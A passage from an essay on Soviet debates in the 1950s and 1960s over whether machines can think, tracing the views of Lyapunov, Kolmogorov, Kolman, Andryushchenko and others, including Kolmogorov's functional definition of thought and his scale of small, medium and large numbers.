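Lyapunov had said that if extrapolation was a separate kind of thinking, puppies should have it too, but if it was a set of learned reflexes, a puppy that had never chased food wouldn't run after the box. The puppies often did nothing, but when they chose they were right 73% of the time, against 72% for the dogs in the first test. This suggests, as Krushinsky thought, that they had the ability but lacked concentration. But nobody said that the puppies had never chased food, so the result doesn't rule out learned reflexes. Other factors can also change the score considerably. The army dogs that chose were right 55% of the time at first and 94% three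 months later, which Krushinsky explained by saying that they had got used to their handlers and now watched them closely.

The young mathematician Vladimir Uspensky offered a simpler explanation, that the dog might not distinguish a box from a bowl, as a newborn elk will follow a person as if the person were its mother. Krushinsky replied that he had even wrapped the box in a blanket until it looked like nothing in particular. Lyapunov added that dogs can tell a circle from an ellipse. These replies are reasonable, but they don't identify the rule that the dog follows, and by the end of the session Lyapunov still called the question open.

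He also proposed starting from human thinking rather than from animals. Researchers could pick out acts of thinking, such as reasoning by analogy or searching at random, describe them in a precise logical language and arrange them by difficulty. They could then ask how each level relates to physiology and how to model it on a machine.

### Control systems and living things

At the same session Lyapunov applied the idea of control to heredity. He described reflexes as a control system within an organism and heredity as one that acts between organisms. If reflexes are a program in the nervous system, one can ask how much of it an animal inherits. He suggested crossing animals that react differently to the same stimulus and seeing whether the reactions separate among their descendants in Mendel's ratios, which would mean a single gene controls them. He also asked whether the program lies in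 the visible structure of the nervous system or in controlling molecules of the kind the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had proposed. Krushinsky doubted that nerve cells worked that way.

Lyapunov described both nervous activity and heredity as control, but he did not conclude that anything with a control system has a mind. At the editorial meeting he had been willing to grant a machine single acts of thought, but not the whole of consciousness. A theory that describes a gene and a reflex in the same terms would need a further condition to determine which control systems think, and he didn't offer one in either discussion.

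The bibliography in Lyapunova and colleagues shows how he developed these interests. He and Sobolev wrote "Cybernetics and Natural Science" for a national conference on the philosophy of science, and it was still being reprinted in 1964, so cybernetics had become much more acceptable in official philosophy. His own "On Some General Questions of Cybernetics" opened the first issue of *Problems of Cybernetics*. "Electronic Calculating Machines and the Nervous System" (1961) is a three-page report of a talk at the Institute of Biophysics. In 1962 he published four pages of theses on training automata in a Kiev volume on self-learning systems.

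By then he was also writing about life in general, in "On Control Systems of Living Nature and the General Understanding of Life Processes". A 1964 volume called *Cybernetics, Thinking, Life* included a related paper of his from 1961 and the survey of theoretical cybernetics he wrote with Yablonsky. In 1966 he and Olga Kulagina published a paper on modelling evolution. None of these papers has "thinking" in its own title, although his 1955 seminar talk did. The titles don't show whether he still denied that machines think.

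### Did Lyapunov change his mind?

One could argue that Lyapunov always had a high opinion of machines and only said so once it was safe. In June 1954 he was defending cybernetics to an audience he still had to win over, and denying that machines think helped him do it. A year later he was bolder at the editorial meeting than in the resulting article, and the transcript shows an editor asking for the kind of change that made the article more cautious. The printed wording is therefore weak evidence of what he believed.

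But this doesn't explain why his remarks changed between November 1954 and May 1955. In November he could imagine a machine noticing that the Michelson experiment contradicted classical physics, but not creating anything fundamentally new. By May he thought a machine could apparently make any single discovery. He made both remarks in meetings whose transcripts stayed unpublished for decades, so censorship of print can't account for the change. The political climate had improved a little in between, which may have made him franker.

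The two positions are also closer than they look. The machine finds non-Euclidean geometry because people gave it Euclid's axioms and told it to vary them. In November Lyapunov had said that a machine can't produce anything absolutely different in quality from what people put in, and he might have said the same about this case. Even in May he insisted that no achievement could ever belong to the machine rather than to a person.

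Most likely, Lyapunov came to expect more of machines but didn't change his view of who deserves the credit for what they do. Nothing a machine does could prove this view wrong, because somebody will always have built the machine or started it. But by the same reasoning, Luzin, who trained Lyapunov, deserves some of the credit for Lyapunov's theorems, and nobody would conclude from this that Lyapunov didn't think.

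## How Kolmogorov, Kolman and Marxist philosophers answered the question

On 6 April 1961 Andrei Kolmogorov, the mathematician who gave probability theory its modern axioms, lectured at Moscow University on "Automata and Life". He said that people could in principle create beings that live and think, and that a materialist has no sound argument against this possibility. Ernest Kolman, the Marxist philosopher who had criticised Lyapunov's proofs at the editorial meeting of 1955, replied that a machine can neither live nor think. *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968) contains a popular account of the lecture and Kolman's reply. Both men thought cybernetics a valuable science, so people could now debate whether machines can think without also debating whether cybernetics should exist.

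### How Kolmogorov changed his mind

A few years earlier Kolmogorov's view had been close to Lyapunov's. In a 1958 article for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, he wrote that machines could in principle take over any strictly limited and formally described area of thinking. He didn't believe that the brain performs any especially subtle operation that can't be automated. Machines differed from people, he wrote, because they only do auxiliary work towards goals that people set. In 1959 he still called the purposeful work of machines a mere appendage to human activity.

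Kolmogorov had already set out part of his later view in theses on cybernetics that he wrote in January 1957. He divided information into messages, which report a state of affairs, and orders, which make an organism or device act in a certain way. Two messages carry the same information if they are compatible with the same possibilities or, where probabilities matter, if they give each possibility the same probability. This definition doesn't depend on what the message is made of, so he applied it equally to a book, a patch of the cerebral cortex and the chromosomes of a germ cell. He added that once scientists had justified such analogies, they could extend psychological words to inanimate machines.

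One of Kolmogorov's examples bears on Lyapunov's 1954 claim that the programmer has already solved the problem. Kolmogorov said that a computer with a program for tabulating a function *y* = *f*(*x*) already contains all the information that will be in the finished table, but that the table presents it in an essentially new form. Similarly, a theorem that a mathematician derives from axioms presents in a new form what the axioms already contain. If drawing out what the instructions already imply isn't thinking, then much of mathematics isn't thinking either.

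In 1957 Kolmogorov left goals out of cybernetics, which he said studied only how to turn messages into orders. By 1961 he thought it also had to explain where goals come from. He asked who sets the goal when heredity passes useful structures on to offspring, and answered that the system itself does, by weeding out unfit specimens and multiplying good ones. If evolution can produce goals through ordinary causes, having a builder doesn't by itself show that a machine could never have goals of its own. But Kolmogorov had no example of a machine that had acquired any.

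### The functional definition of thought

Kolmogorov began with Friedrich Engels's definition of life as a form of existence of protein bodies. He said it was correct as long as people knew only life on Earth, but that space travel might bring them into contact with something alive, or even intelligent, that was built quite differently. It might look like a thin film of mould spread over rocks, and testing it for protein wouldn't show whether it thinks.

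He therefore considered a functional definition, based on what a thing does and not on what it is made of. For example, any material system with which a person can intelligently discuss current problems of science or literature could count as thinking. He said this definition would require us to admit that people could in principle create an artificial thinking being. Today's chatbots arguably meet this definition.

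The word "if" is important here. A model that matches some features of thought need not itself think. But under a functional definition, thinking consists only of having the right functional features, so a model that has all of them is itself a thinking being.

Kolmogorov expected an objective definition mainly because he thought that without one we have no defence against solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. We can't look inside other people's minds, so we rely on what they say and do to judge that they think. This is a good reason to treat behaviour as evidence of thought, but it doesn't show that thought consists of behaviour, just as diagnosing measles from a rash doesn't show that measles is a rash.

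Tondl (1963) raises two further doubts in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky*, a Czech review of the dispute. First, a person's conviction that a machine thinks doesn't make it true. Tondl directs this at Alan Turing, who had proposed asking whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation, but it also applies to Kolmogorov's example. Second, science may eventually drop some of our words for mental life, as chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. In that case, nobody will find the exact definitions Kolmogorov wanted.

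The conversation test is also poorly suited to the mould, which might think without being able to discuss literature with us. Kolmogorov found Turing's question too narrow because it is only about copying a human. He hoped that scientists would learn to infer the inner life of an unfamiliar being from its behaviour, but gave no rule for doing so.

Kolmogorov was more convincing when he answered objections. Some argued from the theory of algorithms that a machine can only work within a formal system, while a person can answer the questions that the system leaves open. He replied that this assumes a person who can answer any question correctly, and by that standard people don't think either. Others doubted that a device working in separate steps could match continuous thought. Kolmogorov gave the example of a slalom skier, who has to plan a smooth curve in advance, and thought the brain probably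 produces even this curve with a discrete mechanism.

### How many parts a mind needs

A common objection was that the brain has too many parts for anyone to imitate. Kolmogorov put the number of nerve cells in the cortex at ten billion. To answer the objection, he sorted numbers by what one can do with them in practice:

- A number is small if one can go through every circuit with that many elements.
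- It is medium if one can go through the elements one by one, but not all the circuits.
- It is large if one can't even go through the elements, and can only devise a system of labels for them.

Three switches have 2³ = 8 joint positions. A lamp may be on or off in each position, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways for the switches to control it, and a patient reader can write them all out. With five switches there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296. So three is a small number for a person and five isn't. Kolmogorov gave these rough orders of magnitude:

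| Number | For a person | For a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 10 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| Large | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ |

A machine can handle bigger numbers than a person in every row, but a number that is large for a person is never medium for a machine. Kolmogorov concluded that if a problem can be solved only by going through a large number of cases, no future technology will solve it. Lyapunov's lift with a hundred buttons, which has about 10³⁰ combinations, would be such a problem if there were no shortcut. This is a limit in principle, but it applies to people as well as machines.

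Kolmogorov expected a model of conscious life to need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain. He based this on his claim that a slalom skier processes more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of hard thinking. He gave no measurements for either, so this is more of a guess than a result.

In the synopsis of the lecture he added an example from poetry. A poem of 400 letters carries on the order of a thousand units of information, a trivial amount even for the technology of 1961. But there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible Russian poems of that length, so a short poem can still be unique.

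Kolmogorov used the phrase "dialectic of the large" for the idea that new qualities appear when enough simple elements are combined. He presented this as good dialectics, although in 1955 the editors of *Voprosy filosofii* had objected to a very similar idea in the article by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, namely that the difference between brain and computer comes down to the number of elements.

Kolmogorov was much less impressed by existing machines. Cybernetics, he said, had dealt only with simple conditioned reflexes, which all vertebrates have, and with formal logic, which people developed very late. Nearly everything in between remained unstudied. He thought that even in a modern adult, formal logic was only an auxiliary calculator that the mind switches on when needed. In 1955 Lyapunov tried to describe how a dog extrapolates, an ability that falls between reflexes and formal logic.

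Kolmogorov's main example of exaggeration was machine music. Programmers stored about 70 cowboy songs in a machine and gave it four notes. The machine found the songs that contained those notes in that order, chose one at random, took the note that came next in it and repeated the process. If it matched seven notes at a time, it would reproduce an existing song to the end, and if it matched two, it would produce a cacophony. Kolmogorov thought people who don't yet understand why some beings need music can imitate only its outward features. He also said that even if engineers could one day build a highly organised living being, it would be debatable whether they should bother.

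### What Kolman accepted and where he drew the line

Kolman had spoken publicly about cybernetics in November 1954 and defended it in his 1955 article "What Is Cybernetics?", so he was not continuing the press criticism of the early 1950s. In his reply to Kolmogorov, he mocks both conservative philosophers and enthusiasts, and he concedes a lot. He refuses to define "machine" in a way that excludes self-reproduction by definition. He also agrees that life should be defined by functions such as growth, reproduction and the regulated exchange of matter and energy with the environment, rather than by its chemistry.

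Kolman then says that engineers may soon build devices that model these functions, but that the devices still won't be alive. This is hard to defend, because a device that takes in material, repairs itself and produces offspring actually performs these functions, unlike a program that only models growth on a screen. If life consists of such functions, Kolman needs another reason to say that the device isn't alive.

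One reason Kolman gives is that people and machines have different origins. Evolution produced people, while people made machines from different materials through social labour. But an artificial diamond is still a diamond, so origin doesn't always matter, and Kolman doesn't explain why it should matter here. He also says that higher forms of matter contain the lower ones but have new laws, and that the French materialist Julien Offray de La Mettrie missed this when he called man a machine. This shows that a thinking being must be more than a simple mechanism, but not that nobody could build such a being.

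Kolman makes a stronger argument when he quotes Kolmogorov's encyclopedia article against him. If a machine writes its own program or forms a hypothesis, he says, it does so only because people programmed it to. This is Lyapunov's argument from 1954, extended to machines that program themselves. Kolmogorov's remarks about evolution partly answer it, since nobody thinks human goals are unreal because natural selection produced them.

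Kolman also argues that machines perform only physical actions, and that only people give those actions meaning. A row of lit lamps on a computer is a number only because someone reads it as one. This seems to be his best argument, but a nerve impulse is a physical event too, so he has to explain how the brain produces meaning. The foreword he wrote with Axel Berg and Viktor Pekelis suggests an answer: thought arises through work and contact with other members of society. That would rule out a machine that calculates alone, but would less clearly rule out one that worked and talked with people.

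Kolman is unsure whether the limits are permanent. He says that many functions of the brain can't be described formally and so can't be handed to a machine. But he allows that people may one day describe sensation, emotion and will formally, and asks only that everyone treat this as a hypothesis. According to the foreword, even if scientists grew artificial organisms with some mental life, there would be little reason to call them machines. This makes "machines can't think" almost true by definition, though Kolman had criticised others for defining "machine" too narrowly.

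In the same collection, the biologist K. Trincher argued from thermodynamics that no machine can fully model life, because every machine loses its structure as it works, while living things preserve theirs and even become more complex. But Trincher compares a single machine with whole populations of living things over many generations. A single animal also wears out, and a population of machines might not if they repaired and replaced one another.

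### Engels and Lenin on both sides

The Marxist philosopher M. N. Andryushchenko argued in 1959 that a machine can't think because it works by the laws of inorganic matter, whereas thought belongs to a higher form of matter. She also said that a machine has no aims, needs or criteria of its own. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961) replied to her from within the same philosophy in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, an exchange first published in Russian in 1960.

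They first answered the charge of idealism. Idealists put mind before matter, but a thinking machine would be a material object. They then answered the charge of mechanicism, the error of reducing higher forms of matter to lower ones. Marxists already believed that life arose from inorganic matter as its organisation became more complex, and nobody called it mechanistic to try to create life in a laboratory. They saw no reason why greater complexity in a machine couldn't similarly produce something like thought.

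An opponent could answer that on Earth consciousness has arisen only in living things. Borshchev and colleagues called this "the very geocentricity" that Engels had mocked, the habit of taking what happens on Earth for a law of the universe. Their reply is fair against anyone who thinks the history of life on Earth proves that thought requires life. But it doesn't show that life is unnecessary for thought, because the single example of Earth can't prove either claim.

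They also described how a machine might have goals. It would receive information from artificial sense organs and store human knowledge. A general algorithm would use both to produce several plans, then choose among them by a criterion such as preserving the machine's own structure. They regarded choosing a plan as something like setting a goal, and carrying it out as pursuing that goal.

Andryushchenko answered that her critics kept switching between two claims. She did not dispute that a machine could have a quality analogous to consciousness, but she denied that it could think. In her view, a reflex helps an animal survive, whereas a toy that steers around an obstacle gains nothing by doing so, and its builder could just as well have made it hit the obstacle repeatedly.

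She thought that real needs come from metabolism. A living thing must exchange matter with its surroundings or die, while a computer can stand switched off at an exhibition and still work later. She was specific about what a machine lacks, which makes this argument more interesting than the general one about higher and lower matter. But some seeds survive for years with very little exchange, and it isn't obvious why a machine that fell apart when unplugged would be any closer to thinking. Needs may well matter to thought even if they don't come from metabolism.

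She also used Karl Marx's comparison of an architect with a bee. The bee builds an excellent cell, but even the worst architect pictures his building before he constructs it, so the same result can come from very different processes. This is a good objection to judging thought by a single product, but it works less well against Kolmogorov, whose example was a whole conversation on difficult subjects.

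Both sides accepted that quantitative changes can produce new qualities. Andryushchenko said that not all of them do, and that adding more electronic valves would never take a machine beyond physics. She expected progress to come from organic synthesis instead, and cited Lenin's remark that sensation in its clear form is connected only with the higher, organic forms of matter. Tondl cited another remark by Lenin, that it is logical to suppose all matter has some capacity akin to sensation, as a reason to use cybernetics to study the different degrees of this capacity. Dialectical materialism didn't determine the answer, because it contained no account of which kinds of organisation are enough for thought.

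### Where Lyapunov stands

The table compares the positions on what thinking is, whether a model could really think, and whether any limit is one of principle.

| Author | What thinking is | Could a model think? | Limit of principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov, 1954–55 | No definition, though a creative act introduces something entirely new | No clear answer; a model matches function, not process | In 1954, machines create nothing fundamentally new; in May 1955, apparently none for single acts |
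| Kolmogorov, 1961 | Possibly whatever does what thinking beings do | Yes, on a functional definition | None that applies only to machines |
| Kolman, 1968 | A generalised reflection of reality, produced by the brain | No | Machines only serve human purposes |
| Andryushchenko, 1960 | A product of living and social matter | No | Yes, for inorganic machines |
| Borshchev and colleagues, 1960 | A function of highly organised matter | Yes, or something analogous | None |

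Lyapunov's case against thinking machines is closest to Kolmogorov's 1958 encyclopedia article. Both men expected machines to do whatever people could describe exactly, and both credited people for what the machines did. Lyapunov signed the 1955 article that lists differences between brains and computers, but his own argument didn't depend on living cells, metabolism or society, unlike Andryushchenko's and much of Kolman's.

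The biggest gap in Lyapunov's position concerns models. In November 1955 he told his seminar that a model resembles an animal in function but not in process. Kolmogorov could have replied that function is all that matters. The engineers Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky took the opposite side in their reply to Kolmogorov, arguing that as machines take over more human functions, they work less and less like people. Tondl points out that the two sides mean different things by a "property". An artificial kidney has the same property as a real one if it can safely do the same job, even though it is made differently. In his lecture and his 1955 remarks, Lyapunov doesn't say whether thinking is a property of this kind.

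Lyapunov had an opportunity to give his view in 1961, when Kolmogorov wrote to Berg, the head of the Academy of Sciences' cybernetics council, to explain the main points of his lecture. Kolmogorov sent a copy to Lyapunov, who was Berg's deputy. Pospelov and Fet published the letter and its covering note in their 2001 collection *Kolmogorov and Cybernetics*. In the letter, Kolmogorov said that a functional definition would make artificial thinking beings possible in principle. But in the note he asked for Lyapunov's opinion only on another point, that the real successes of cybernetics were more modest than popular books suggested. No reply from Lyapunov appears with the letter. An unsigned commentary on the letter quotes Berg's own view from 1962, that machines do not think and never will, because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can.
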